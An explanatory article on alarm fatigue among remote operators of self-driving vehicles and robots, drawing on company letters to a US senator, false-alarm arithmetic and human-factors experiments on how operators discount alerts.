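# Alarm fatigue among remote robot operators

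## Remote robot operators and the requests they answer

Alarm fatigue is a slower, weaker or absent response to alerts after exposure to many that needed no action. It may affect remote operators, who answer questions from robots or vehicles at a distance, or intervene when the machines cannot continue. An alert is any message that calls for an operator's attention. Many of the alerts these operators see are help requests, which call for an answer, a confirmation or an action from the operator, often about small matters such as a blocked lane or a back seat that may need cleaning. Rarely, an alert concerns an emergency, in which a late or wrong response could cause injury or serious damage. Hundreds of small requests may accustom an operator to responding slowly, even to an emergency.

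Some of the most detailed public descriptions of remote operators' work come from self-driving vehicle companies. In February 2026 Edward Markey, a US senator from Massachusetts, sent questions about remote operators to seven companies that run or test these vehicles: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. All seven replied. The companies have products to defend, and outsiders have checked little of what they wrote. Their letters also cover only road vehicles, so it is unclear how far the descriptions apply to delivery robots, warehouse robots and humanoids.

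At most of these companies, operators advise vehicles that drive themselves. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, compared the specialists who support Aurora's driverless trucks to the dispatchers who already talk to human truckers. The specialists supply information or advice, and the automated driving system (the sensors and software that drive the truck) acts on it only if it can do so safely. According to Karen Steakley's letter for Tesla, the company's operators can also, as a last resort, take direct control of a car that is almost stationary and drive it at up to 10 mph.

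### One request, from doubt to answer

Samuel Wempe's letter for Motional, a robotaxi company with its operators in Las Vegas, gives an example of how a request is handled. A car reaches a pick-up area with unusual traffic controls. Its software detects that the situation is unusual, stops the car safely and sends the operations center a request with a description of the scene and a proposed plan. The operator, who can see through the exterior cameras and sensors, approves the plan or suggests another path, such as two consecutive lane changes to get around a blocked lane. The software checks the surroundings again when it carries out the plan. If an object has appeared in the path, the car stays where it is, whatever the operator advised. If advice cannot solve the problem, the car remains stopped and Motional may send someone in person.

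Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, pools its remote operators. Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, wrote to Markey that each request goes to an available operator certified for that type of request, who then returns to the pool and takes the next one from any vehicle. The average time from request to advice is "a matter of seconds". The median one-way transmission delay is about 150 milliseconds for the American centers and 250 for those abroad, so a round trip accounts for only about half a second or less. Most of the remaining time is spent by a person reading, deciding and entering an answer. Alarm fatigue would lengthen that human part, but an average would hide it. If an operator who usually takes four seconds once took forty on an important request, the average would barely change.

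Interiano wrote that an Aurora truck should remain safe if nobody answers its request, because it would carry out a safe maneuver such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo, Motional, Nuro and Zoox describe similar fallbacks for a lost connection. For most requests, then, the designers intend a late answer to cause only a delay.

### What robots ask about

The simplest requests are confirmations. Waymo's operators check whether a car is clean or still occupied. At May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttle and ride services, the vehicle may propose a maneuver outside its pre-approved behavior, and an operator approves it or suggests an alternative. At Cruise, the robotaxi company General Motors has since closed, chief executive Kyle Vogt wrote in 2023 that many sessions were seconds-long checks on whether it was OK to proceed. Slashdot's *Cruise Confirms Robotaxis Rely On Human Assistance Every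 Four To Five Miles* relays his comments from CNBC.

A stuck robot needs more from its operator than a simple approval. In 2022 about 90% of Motional's remote interactions concerned unusual static obstacles. The company has since improved how its software changes lanes and avoids obstacles, and the share is now about 6%. The total number of requests may not have fallen, but the mix can change almost completely in four years, and with it what an experienced operator expects from a request. A stuck car can also be a public nuisance without being an emergency for anyone inside. KALW's *New federal bill would create safety regulations for driverless cars* (2026) describes dozens of Waymo cars that jammed San Francisco's Presidio for hours on July 4, 2026, some months after a power outage had stalled others across the city. It also quotes the city's fire chief, who complained that such vehicles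 divert firefighters and paramedics from emergencies.

Equipment faults differ from both because the problem is in the robot, not its surroundings. Tesla's operators can reboot a car's systems remotely. A fault in a shared system can disable many vehicles at once. In *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*, Hively (2026) mentions a malfunction that stopped at least 100 robotaxis in Wuhan, China.

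Few requests are genuine emergencies. The best-documented example is a Cruise crash in San Francisco in October 2023, in which a robotaxi hit a woman whom another car had thrown into its path, then dragged her 20 feet while trying to pull over. According to Fortune (2024), operators in a control room in Scottsdale, Arizona, learned of the crash within seconds. But by the time a three-second video appeared on their screens, the car's software had already misclassified the event as a side collision and begun to pull over. Cruise's internal investigation never established exactly what the operators saw.

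That account shows that an operator may have only a few seconds of video and a classification that understates what happened, though nothing in it attributes the harm to alarm fatigue. In this case the safe fallback, pulling over, itself did harm. Waymo designs its cars to pull over after a collision whether or not an operator confirms it, with an alert that should reach an operator in about 100 milliseconds. Pulling over is sensible after most crashes, but in an exceptional one a person may have to recognize very quickly that it is the wrong response.

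### Requests that needed nobody

Unlike these rare cases, some alerts needed no response. A false alarm is an alert that reports a condition that isn't present, and a sleeping passenger can cause one. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) opens with Ditto Kasendar, who was riding home late from a birthday party when Los Angeles firefighters opened the door and asked if he was OK. Those calls went to the emergency services, but a remote operator with a report of an unresponsive rider would face the same uncertainty about whether the rider was asleep or in trouble.

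A trivial request reports a real condition that needs no human help or has no serious consequence, such as a double-parked van that a car could have steered around on its own. A request is self-clearing if its cause disappears, or the robot resolves it, before an operator answers, as when the van drives off. A request can be both trivial and self-clearing. These requests may feel much the same to the operator, because the outcome would have been the same without a human.

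Companies produce such requests on purpose. McNamara wrote that Waymo's system contacts an operator in ambiguous situations "even if the ADS [automated driving system] can confidently proceed", and he presented this as a useful redundancy. Cruise did the same, according to a spokesperson quoted by Gizmodo, who said that the cars often opened a session proactively. A human answer takes seconds, so a car that asks early may have the answer by the time it needs one, while a car that waits until it is certain it needs help will stand in the road for those seconds. The drawback is a stream of requests that turn out to need no answer. Vogt considered this drawback small. He wrote that Cruise's cars were in remote sessions 2 to 4% of the time and that reducing this further would not save much. His calculation includes the operators' time but not any effect that needless requests may have on how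 operators treat the next one.

Waymo's letter contains the strongest public statement on how common self-clearing requests are. In it, McNamara wrote that a "vast majority" of requests are "independently resolved by the ADS before an agent even provides an answer". He gave no figure, and in the same sentence he wrote that "a significant portion" of requests end without advice from an operator, which could mean a much smaller share. The outside audit that Waymo cites, by the certification company TÜV SÜD, covered training, daily practice and whether the work counts as assistance or as remote driving. By Waymo's own description, it did not cover how requests end.

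If the claim is right, its implications for operators depend on when the requests clear, which Waymo didn't say. If a request clears while still waiting in the pool, no operator sees it or learns anything from it. If it clears while an operator is studying the scene, that operator sees their work wasted, perhaps dozens of times in a shift. McNamara's phrase, before the agent "provides an answer", covers both possibilities. Vogt was more specific about Cruise, saying that many requests cleared before the human even looked.

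In the second situation, an operator has good reason to expect the next request to resolve itself too, so waiting a moment would be a reasonable and usually harmless habit. Waymo measures operators on correctness and handling time, and immediately withdraws certification for mistakes. Measuring handling time discourages waiting but may also encourage operators to glance quickly instead of looking carefully. The threat of losing certification does the opposite. Waymo has published nothing that shows which pressure has the stronger effect.

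Vehicles do not always reject an operator's bad advice. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car in Austin passed a stopped school bus after an operator gave it wrong information, though every company in the inquiry said its vehicles can reject such advice.

### Alarm fatigue, overload and quiet

Late answers can have other causes, and two are easy to mistake for alarm fatigue. One is overload, when an operator receives too many requests to answer in time. The other is loss of attention during long quiet periods.

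Hypothetical numbers help to separate alarm fatigue from overload and from inattention during quiet periods. Suppose an operator gets ten requests an hour, and nine of them clear themselves. She has plenty of time and a request every six minutes, so if she is slow to answer the tenth, alarm fatigue is the only plausible explanation of the three. If she instead gets 200 real requests in an hour and each needs 30 seconds, she has 100 minutes of work to do in 60, and the queue grows however seriously she takes each request. If she gets a single request in a whole night shift, she has no queue and no history of needless alerts, but she may be looking elsewhere when it arrives.

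The remedies differ too. A second operator would solve the overload by cutting the 100 minutes of work to 50 each. In the case of ten requests an hour, a second operator would make the shift quieter for both without changing the share of needless requests.

Alarm fatigue is different from ordinary tiredness, which is what the companies' letters mean by "fatigue". May Mobility gives its operators a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Aurora, which runs 12-hour shifts, trains its staff to recognize fatigue and gives them time off for it. Waymo comes closest to addressing alarm fatigue, with a program that assesses "cognitive overload", and it lets operators log out whenever they need a break. These measures are worthwhile, but a well-rested operator can still have stopped taking alerts seriously.

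How companies organize the work affects which of these problems is likely. Waymo's operators do not watch vehicles between requests, and Tesla's connect to a car only when internal software assigns them to it. They therefore can't overlook a hazard on a screen they are supposed to be monitoring, but they also can't notice when a car needs help and doesn't ask for it.

### How many requests, and for how many people

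Waymo said in *Advice, not control*, a blog post of February 17, 2026, that it had about 70 operators on duty worldwide at any given time, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles that drove over four million miles and gave over 400,000 rides a week. That is about 43 vehicles per operator. The ratio somewhat overstates the system's independence, since 3,000 is the whole fleet and not the number of cars on the road at one moment. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* describes the operators as "overseeing" the fleet, which is misleading because they only answer requests.

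Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare* also misreads the 70 as Waymo's total staff of remote operators. Keeping 70 people on duty around the clock takes nearly 300 people working 40 hours a week. The figure also can't be applied to later dates. Herger (2026), in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*, put the fleet at 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles in October 2026, and Waymo does not seem to have published a newer operator count. Ratios differ at other companies. The Chinese company Pony.ai reported one remote operator for every 20 vehicles in early 2025, according to Human Progress, a secondary source.

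The relevant measure for alarm fatigue is requests per operator, not vehicles per operator. Waymo's four million miles a week, spread over 168 hours and 70 operators, come to roughly 340 miles of driving per operator per hour. Waymo's request rate is missing, but in 2023 Cruise confirmed a session roughly every four to five miles. At that rate, each Waymo operator would face about 70 to 85 requests an hour. Waymo's real rate is probably well below Cruise's, since McNamara wrote that requests per mile have fallen materially over time. If it were a hundred times lower than Cruise's, an operator would get less than one request an hour.

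The public figures are consistent with both a hectic job and a nearly idle one, so they don't show whether overload, alarm fatigue or inactivity should be the main concern at Waymo, even though Waymo has published more than most companies.

### What the companies would not disclose

In one of 14 questions, Senator Edward J. Markey asked companies how often their vehicles request remote assistance, per mile or per trip, and what proportion of sessions change the vehicle's driving plan. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, published by his office, reports that all seven companies declined to say how often operators intervene.

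Waymo and May Mobility declined to give the frequency, claiming confidentiality, and May Mobility added that such figures would not be comparable between companies. Interiano wrote only that the frequency "varies". Tesla skipped the question, and its letter goes from item 1(b) to item 1(d). Motional volunteered the change in its share of obstacle requests but gave no rate.

Markey's office wants the number of requests because frequent help would undermine the companies' claims to autonomy. McNamara answered that the raw count is not material to the driving system's performance because so many requests resolve themselves. He has a point about the driving system, since a car that often requests help out of caution may drive no worse than one that seldom does. But the count matters for operators, because seeing a request resolve itself could dull their response to the next one. The companies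 already collect data they could use to study this. Waymo logs every interaction and breaks down request frequency by city and time of day, Motional tracks the time its operators take to connect and to resolve a request, and May Mobility searches a database of interactions for sessions an operator could have handled better. None of the letters reports how quickly operators respond to emergencies as opposed to routine requests.

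None of the seven seems to have published a request rate since. New rules may produce related data. California's Department of Motor Vehicles updated its regulations on April 28, 2026, according to a background paper for a California State Assembly hearing (2026). The department's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* lists system failures, vehicle immobilizations and hard braking among the things companies must now report, but does not list a count of help requests. The new rules also set standards for remote operators. The department dropped its old requirement to report every deactivation of autonomous mode, explaining that those reports, which included precautionary and routine interventions, had given no meaningful insight into safety. McNamara makes much the same argument against counting requests.

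Other channels have yielded little. Abdelhalim (2026), in *Millions of Trips, 'Waymo' Empty Miles*, found that California's public robotaxi reports were heavily redacted at the companies' request, although monthly totals of trips, passengers and miles remain public. Markey has asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, to investigate remote assistance, and he is also drafting legislation. Maxwell (2026), in *San Mateo Congressman Introduces Federal Bill Regulating Robotaxis During Emergencies*, also mentions the AV Safety Data Act, a bill that would require public data on unexpected stops and on vehicles that block emergency crews. Such data would include some of the cases where help came too late or did not work, but not the many earlier requests that an operator had answered or seen disappear.

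## Why most alerts about rare emergencies are false

Robot companies do not publish how many of their emergency alerts are false. Most probably are, even when the software is very good, because emergencies are so rare. The argument below is mostly arithmetic about a hypothetical fleet, and the few relevant experiments took place in laboratories.

### Hits, misses and the alert threshold

A delivery robot's software may have to decide whether the robot has just hit someone. Its evidence is a jolt recorded by the motion sensor, a blurred camera image, and perhaps a noise. A collision usually causes a jolt, but so does a pothole, and a light collision with a child may cause a weaker jolt than a deep pothole would. Signal detection theory, a standard mathematical account of such decisions, treats the evidence as a single score. Emergencies tend to score higher than ordinary events, but their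 scores overlap, so no cut-off separates them perfectly.

The alert threshold is the score at which the system raises an alert. An alert is a hit during an emergency and a false alarm otherwise. Silence is a miss during an emergency and a correct silence otherwise. The hit rate, H, is the share of emergencies that trigger an alert. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of occasions without an emergency that trigger an alert.

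A lower threshold catches more light collisions but also flags more potholes, so H and F both rise. A higher threshold reduces both. Moving the threshold doesn't change how far apart the two ranges of scores are, which the theory calls sensitivity. To get more hits without more false alarms, engineers have to increase sensitivity, for example with a better sensor.

A false-alarm rate (F) of 1% means that 1% of the occasions without an emergency produce an alert, and there may be an enormous number of such occasions. It is easy to misread this rate as meaning that 1% of alerts are false.

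### The share of alerts that are true

An operator who receives an alert needs to know how likely it is to be true. The measure for this is the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are true. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, point out that operators can form a rough idea of this share from experience, whereas H and F stay hidden from them. The share depends on H, F and the base rate, p, which is how often an emergency occurs among all the occasions checked:

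positive predictive value = pH / (pH + (1 − p)F)

The fraction is the share of all checks that produce a true alert, divided by the share that produce any alert, true or false.

Suppose a fleet's software makes 100,000 checks a day, roughly one a minute for each of 70 robots. Ten of those checks fall in an emergency, so p is 0.0001. The software has a hit rate of 0.95 and a false-alarm rate of 0.01. On average, it raises 9.5 true alerts a day and misses one emergency every two days. The other 99,990 checks produce about 1,000 false alarms, so just over 0.9% of the day's roughly 1,009 alerts are true.

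A company could still describe this software as 99% accurate, because 99% of its checks give the right answer. Accuracy means very little when emergencies are this rare, since software that never raised an alert would be right in 99.99% of checks and miss every emergency.

Raising the hit rate would hardly help the operator. With H at 1.0, the software would raise 10 true alerts instead of 9.5, and 99% of its alerts would still be false. Lowering the false-alarm rate would help far more. For half of the alerts to be true, the 99,990 harmless checks could produce only 9.5 false alarms. This requires an F of about 0.000095, or one false alarm in about 10,500 harmless checks instead of one in 100.

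Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) wrote in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* that even a very sensitive automatic warning detector with a very strict threshold often has a low predictive value, because the danger it is meant to detect is usually so unlikely. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, applied the same reasoning to devices that warn car drivers of an impending crash. Even if such a device has a high hit rate and a low false-alarm rate, only a small proportion of its alarms will point to a real collision.

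Police in Cardiff had this problem in 2017, when they used facial recognition to look for wanted people at a football final. According to Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms*, the software scanned about 170,000 faces and flagged 2,470, of which 2,297 were false matches. That is a false-alarm rate of about 1.4%, close to the hypothetical fleet's. About 7% of the flags were correct, a larger share than the fleet's, because wanted people were more common in that crowd than emergencies are among the fleet's checks. The software correctly flagged 173 people, or about one in every 980 scanned, whereas the fleet has one emergency in 10,000 checks.

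Designers can partly control the base rate. Scientific American notes that doctors usually order a test for patients who already have symptoms, so a positive result means more than it would in the general population. A robot could likewise run its collision check only after a sudden stop or jolt. If this cut the fleet's 100,000 checks to 5,000 and still covered nine of the ten emergencies, the software would raise about 8.6 true alerts and 50 false ones, so about 15% of alerts would be true. The software would miss the tenth emergency because it began without a sudden stop or jolt.

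Checking more often produces more false alarms. If the 70 robots checked every second with the same F, they would produce about 60,000 false alarms a day. The real increase would probably be smaller, because a robot that mistakes a shadow for a person will often repeat the mistake a second later, and the software can merge the repeats into one alert.

### Correct requests that hide the emergencies

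Suppose the fleet sends 2,000 trivial requests a day in addition to its emergency alerts. The daily total is then about 3,009 messages, of which 9.5, or about one in 317, concern a real emergency. An operator who answers 100 messages in a shift would see a real emergency about once every three shifts.

Trivial requests count as correct because they report real conditions, so they would raise the share of the fleet's messages that are correct to about two-thirds. The company could truthfully publish that figure even though only one message in 317 would concern an emergency.

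Even if better detection eliminated every false alarm, the 2,000 trivial requests would remain, and about one message in 212 would concern an emergency. The company could improve that ratio only by reducing the number of trivial requests or separating them from emergency alerts. Waymo and Cruise increase the number of trivial requests by having their cars ask for help early.

### Why designers choose low thresholds

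If designers raised the threshold, a larger share of alerts would be true, but the software would miss more emergencies. The table shows how many it would miss in the hypothetical fleet. It assumes that the scores of emergencies and of harmless events follow bell curves of equal width, a common simplification, and it leaves out the trivial requests. Only the threshold changes from row to row, so the software is equally able to tell emergencies from harmless events throughout.

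| Threshold | Emergencies detected per day | Emergencies missed per day | False alarms per day | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 9.9 | 0.1 | 5,000 | 0.2% |
| Low (the example above) | 9.5 | 0.5 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Higher | 8.1 | 1.9 | 100 | 7.5% |
| High | 5.4 | 4.6 | 5.4 | 50% |

For half of this software's alerts to be correct, it would have to miss nearly half of the fleet's emergencies. Few companies would accept missing that many collisions with people.

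The best threshold depends on how much harm a missed emergency does compared with a false alarm. If one missed emergency is as bad as 1,000 needless interruptions, the low threshold does as much harm each day as 1,500 interruptions, with 1,000 from its false alarms and 500 from the half an emergency it misses on average. The equivalent figure is 5,100 for the very low threshold, about 2,000 for the higher one and about 4,600 for the high one. The least harmful of the four settings is therefore one at which more than 99% of alerts are false. According to Wickens and Colcombe's *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, designers typically set thresholds low because they assume that a miss is worse than a false alarm.

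A second argument for a low threshold is that an alert only has to get a person to check whether the emergency is real. If an operator examined all 1,009 alerts and was as good a judge as the software, with a hit rate of 0.95 and a false-alarm rate of 0.01, she would correctly identify about nine emergencies and wrongly accept about ten false alarms. Nearly half of the cases she acted on would be real. At 30 seconds per alert, the work would take about eight and a half hours, or roughly one person's shift, which may be a cheap way for a company to find nine emergencies a day.

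Some teams set low thresholds without such a calculation. In a review of how people use and neglect automation, Parasuraman and Riley wrote that false alarms commonly lead operators to neglect a system, and that this often happens because nobody considered the base rate when setting the balance between false alarms and misses. If a team tested its software on recordings half of which showed collisions, about 99% of the alerts would be true at the fleet's H and F, compared with less than 1% in service.

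### When the operator's reaction counts

Both arguments for a low threshold depend on the operator treating the thousandth alert like the first. The first argument assigns the same fixed loss to each false alarm, and the second assumes that the operator examines every alert with equal care. But Getty and colleagues observed that people tend to respond late, or not at all, when few warnings are true. A false alarm therefore interrupts the operator and also weakens the response to later alerts, including true ones.

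In *Systems with Human Monitors*, Sorkin and Woods (1985) analyzed the alarm and the person as one system. They considered flight decks, power plants and automated factories, where an automatic monitor alerts a person, who may then study the data and confirm or overrule it. Designers usually choose the threshold that gives the best balance of detections and false alarms for the alarm alone. In their mathematical model, this threshold was not the best one for the alarm and the person together. The combined performance depended heavily on how the threshold interacted with the person's way of monitoring, so designers could improve it a great deal by considering the operator's workload when they set the threshold.

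In the hypothetical fleet, raising the threshold can increase the number of emergencies that get a prompt response, even though the software detects fewer of them. Suppose operators respond promptly to 60% of alerts at the low threshold, when they get about 1,009 a day, and to 90% at the higher threshold, when they get about 108. At the low threshold, the software detects 9.5 emergencies and operators respond promptly to 5.7. At the higher threshold, it detects 8.1 and they respond promptly to 7.3. The higher threshold does better on this count whenever the rate of prompt responses at the low threshold is less than about 85% of the rate at the higher one. The count excludes late responses, which can still help when an emergency develops slowly.

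The model of Sorkin and Woods also allows for errors that the alarm and the person share. Remote operators often see the scene only through the robot's cameras, so mud on a lens can mislead both the operator and the software. The calculation in which the operator correctly picked out nine emergencies is probably too optimistic, because it assumes that her errors were independent of the software's.

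One of their conclusions, as Wickens and Colcombe summarize it, is that a person with an alarm may do better than a person alone only when the false-alarm rate is relatively low. This applies less well to robots. A pilot without an alarm can still look out of the window, but Waymo's operators have no such view between requests. Missing an emergency is therefore more serious for them, which is a reason to keep the alarm threshold lower than the model might suggest for a cockpit.

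Experiments have produced mixed results. In *Do we really need more stages?*, students ran a simulated chemical plant and had to repair faulty batches with the help of an alarm. Those with a stricter alarm left fewer faulty batches unrepaired than those with a more sensitive one, even though the stricter alarm missed more faults. Students with the stricter alarm acted on nearly every alert, while most of those with the sensitive alarm ignored some. However, the students could not check whether an alert was true, as a remote operator usually can.

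Wickens and Colcombe found an advantage for the lower threshold. Student pilots did a tracking task, similar to keeping a plane steady, while a traffic display warned them of possible collisions. The pilots complied less when the alert produced four false alarms for every miss than when it produced as many false alarms as misses, but they judged conflicts more accurately and tracked better. Wickens and Colcombe concluded that some extra false alarms are justified because alerts that miss too many conflicts seem to be harmful.

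But the events in both experiments were far more common than emergencies are in a robot fleet. About 30% of the batches in the chemical plant were faulty. More than half of the aircraft in the pilots' task were on a conflicting course, so 42 of 58 alerts were true even at the lower threshold. An alert system with the same hit and false-alarm rates as the cockpit one would give the hypothetical fleet about nine true alerts and 47,000 false ones a day.

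## How operators learn to discount alerts

The cry-wolf effect is the loss of response to an alarm because of its earlier false alarms. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz made it a research subject in his early 1980s book *Cry Wolf: The Psychology of False Alarms*. Later researchers, such as Wickens and Colcombe, cite the book for the effect. Alarm fatigue is broader, because trivial and self-clearing requests may also make an operator less responsive.

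The evidence below comes mostly from students at computers and drivers in a simulator, with some from air traffic controllers at work and none from remote robot operators.

### Compliance and reliance

Joachim Meyer suggested in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001) that trust in a warning system has two dimensions, compliance and reliance. He developed the distinction in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*. Compliance means acting promptly when an alert sounds, as when an operator opens a delivery robot's camera as soon as it reports a possible collision. Reliance means trusting that nothing is wrong while no alert sounds, and so not checking, as when she leaves the other robots' cameras closed because none of them has sent an alert.

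In principle, false alarms and misses should affect these two responses separately. False alarms give operators reason to comply less with alerts, while misses give them reason to rely less on silence and check more. If the software never missed a collision, an operator could safely ignore every silent robot, even if nine out of ten alerts were false.

Some remote operators, such as Waymo's, do not watch cars between requests, so they have to rely on alerts whether or not they trust that a car is fine when it sends none. They can still choose how quickly and carefully to respond.

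### Matching the response to the alarm

People often respond to only some of the alarms from an unreliable system. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, found that about 90% of their participants responded to roughly the share of alarms that they could expect to be true. Someone who expects 60% of alarms to be true, for example, would answer about 60% of them. The other 10% or so of participants answered either all of the alarms or none.

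Probability matching, or answering alerts about as often as they prove true, is usually a poor strategy. Suppose 20 of 100 alerts are true and all 100 look alike. An operator who answers 20 at random will pick about four true alerts and 16 false ones. She will make the right choice in about 68 cases, while ignoring every alert would be right in 80. Answering every alert would be right in only 20 cases but would miss no emergency. Whether it is better to answer every alert or none depends on how much harm a missed emergency does, but a random mixture can't beat the better of the two. Ellerby and Tunney describe the same tendency in choices between uncertain rewards in *Probability Matching on a Simple Simulated Foraging Task*. People spread their choices even when this lowers their total reward, apparently by instinct, though they may be able to overrule it.

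Matching would be disastrous in the hypothetical fleet, where just under 1% of alerts are true. An operator who answered that share of alerts, chosen at random, would answer nine or ten of the day's 1,009. The software detects 9.5 real emergencies a day, but she would respond to only about one every eleven days.

Real operators would probably do better, because alerts rarely all look alike. If camera images show which alerts are suspicious, an operator who opens only 20 in 100 may still find most of the true ones. In laboratory experiments with alarms that were right at most half the time, people ignored far fewer alarms when they could check whether each one was true. But workload from other tasks affected this benefit, and a remote operator may be helping one robot when another sends an alert.

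### A sensible delay or a dulled response

A slow response can be a reasonable decision. Suppose an operator is guiding one robot around a blocked sidewalk when another reports a possible collision. She can switch at once or finish first. Switching has a cost, C, because the first robot stays stuck and she has to study its surroundings again later. Finishing first costs nothing if the alert is false, but if it is true, the delay does extra harm, L. With V as the probability that the alert is true, the expected harm of waiting is V × L. She should therefore interrupt her task when

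V × L > C, or equivalently when V > C / L.

If one interruption counts as one unit of harm (C = 1) and a 20-second delay in a genuine emergency does as much harm as 500 interruptions, the operator should switch whenever more than 0.2% of such alerts are true. In the fleet, about 0.9% are true, so waiting does as much harm on average as 4.7 interruptions. She should therefore switch at once, even though the alert is almost certainly false. With the very low alert threshold in the earlier table, only about 0.2% of alerts are true, and switching and waiting are about equally good.

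Now suppose the second robot reports a blocked lane instead. Three in ten such requests need her help, and when one does, a 20-second delay does as much harm as two interruptions. Waiting therefore does as much harm on average as 0.6 interruptions, which is less than one, so she should finish first. An operator can be right to respond more slowly to an alert that is far more likely to be true, if the delay would do less harm.

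The rule works only if the operator's estimates are good, and experience is a poor guide to rare events. About 39% of operators who answered 100 of the fleet's alerts would see no real emergencies. They might reasonably conclude that V is near zero, and under the rule they would then wait.

A different explanation is desensitization, in which repeated exposure weakens the reaction itself, so that an operator notices an alert later or feels less urgency. This happens even when the alert matters and she has nothing else to do. Either explanation fits the late responses that Getty and colleagues observed when warnings were mostly false.

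Observing idle operators would help test whether operators follow this rule. When they have no task to interrupt, C is close to zero, so under the rule they should respond immediately even to an alert that is probably false. If operators with a long history of false alarms respond just as slowly when idle as when busy, they are probably not just weighing the interruption against the chance that the alert is real.

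A stricter test would have one group work for several weeks with an alarm that is nearly always false, and another with a reliable one. Both groups would then switch to a new alarm that is right nine times out of ten, with no other work to do. The researchers would have to ask both groups how reliable they think the new alarm is, because people who have heard hundreds of false alarms may not believe it is better. If the delay was a reasoned decision, the groups should respond equally fast when their estimates match. If the first group stays slower despite giving the same estimate, desensitization is the likelier cause.

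The reason operators discount alerts would matter to a robot company. Accurately telling operators which alerts are usually true should quickly change a reasoned decision to discount them, but it might do little for operators who have become desensitized.

### When false alarms also weaken reliance

According to the simple account, false alarms reduce compliance but don't affect reliance. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested this in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006; published as a journal article in 2007) with 32 students at the University of Illinois. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting ball in position while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge, and pressed a key if the gauge's value left a safe range. The value did so in 40 of the 80 half-minute trials that followed the practice.

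One group of students had no alarm, and another had a perfect one. The third group's alarm caught all 40 failures but gave 32 false alarms. The fourth group's alarm gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The researchers told the third and fourth groups which kind of error to expect.

As expected, false alarms reduced compliance. Although 56% of their alarms were true, students in the false-alarm group took an average of 1.69 seconds to respond to a true one, compared with 0.41 seconds for students with the perfect alarm. But the false-alarm group eventually agreed with 93% of the true alarms and only 35% of the false ones, so they probably spent much of the extra time checking the gauge, which looks more like caution than desensitization. Misses did not slow the response to alarms; students with the miss-prone alarm took 0.37 seconds.

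The researchers measured errors in the joystick task during the first seconds of each trial, before any failure or alarm. Surprisingly, students in the false-alarm group kept the ball in position much less well than students with the perfect alarm, which suggests that they were watching the gauge. They had no reason to watch it before an alarm, because their alarm never missed a failure. The same difference appeared in trials with no failure and no alarm.

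Dixon and colleagues offer three possible reasons. The number of alarms may have kept drawing the students' attention to the gauge. People also notice a false alarm immediately but may not notice a miss until much later, if at all, so false alarms may make the whole system seem error-prone. Or the students may have looked at the gauge in advance to be ready to judge the next alarm, although they did not judge it faster. The experiment can't separate these explanations. It also had only about eight students per group, and the researchers inferred where the students were looking from their joystick errors.

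A difference in misses may explain why the result seems to conflict with the experiment by Wickens and Colcombe, in which student pilots tracked better with the alert that gave more false alarms. Lowering the alert threshold in that experiment raised false alarms from 10 to 16 but cut misses from 10 to 4, which may have helped the pilots more than the extra false alarms harmed them. The students in Dixon's false-alarm group had 32 more false alarms than those with the perfect alarm, and no fewer misses.

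If a remote operator with several camera feeds relied less on alerts to flag problems, she would glance at silent robots when she should be concentrating on the one she was helping. False alarms could then cause mistakes in work unrelated to the alerts.

### Alarms that make sense to the person

Some needless alarms seem to do little damage, or even to help. Lees and Lee (2007), in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, put 64 drivers in a simulator for about 27 minutes. Each met 12 harmless events, such as an oversized vehicle drifting into their lane and back, and five dangerous ones. A quarter of the drivers had no collision warning, and another quarter had one that sounded only for the five dangerous events.

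The remaining drivers had one of two warning systems that each sounded 17 times, five of them (29%) for real dangers. One system also warned of the 12 harmless events. Lees and Lee call these unnecessary alarms, because the driver did not need them but could see what had set them off. The other system gave 12 false alarms at seemingly random moments, 100 meters before or after those events.

The share of true alarms was not all that mattered to drivers. It was the same for both systems, but drivers braked after 82% of the unnecessary alarms and only 35% of the false ones. Part of this difference arose because an unnecessary alarm came with a vehicle in view, and some drivers would have braked for it anyway. The four dangerous events that developed slowly are a better comparison, because every warning system sounded for them. In those events, drivers used to unnecessary alarms braked more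 often than any other group. Drivers used to false alarms had to swerve more often, much like drivers with no warning at all. On a trust scale from 1 to 5, the system with unnecessary alarms scored 3.8, the accurate one 3.3 and the one with false alarms 2.5.

Lees and Lee explain this by separating a system's performance from its process, which is how it detects hazards. False alarms and unnecessary alarms are both failures of performance, but a driver can learn from an unnecessary alarm what the system reacts to, which makes the next one easier to interpret. They recommend that designers put more effort into eliminating false alarms than unnecessary ones.

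Lees and Lee's experiment could detect only large effects, and the groups did not differ in the fifth dangerous event, when a parked car suddenly pulled out. They also warn that drivers may find unnecessary alarms annoying over time, and 12 in half an hour is a short exposure compared with months of shifts. Among drivers distracted by a touch-screen task, those with the discredited false-alarm system still lifted their foot off the accelerator sooner in the slower dangerous events than those with no warning.

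A trivial request from a robot resembles an unnecessary alarm if the operator can see the double-parked van that prompted it. A request whose cause clears before she looks may be closer to a false alarm. If the van has already left, she sees a robot that asked for help on an empty street, and the live video doesn't show her that the request was correct when the robot sent it.

### No cry-wolf effect among air traffic controllers

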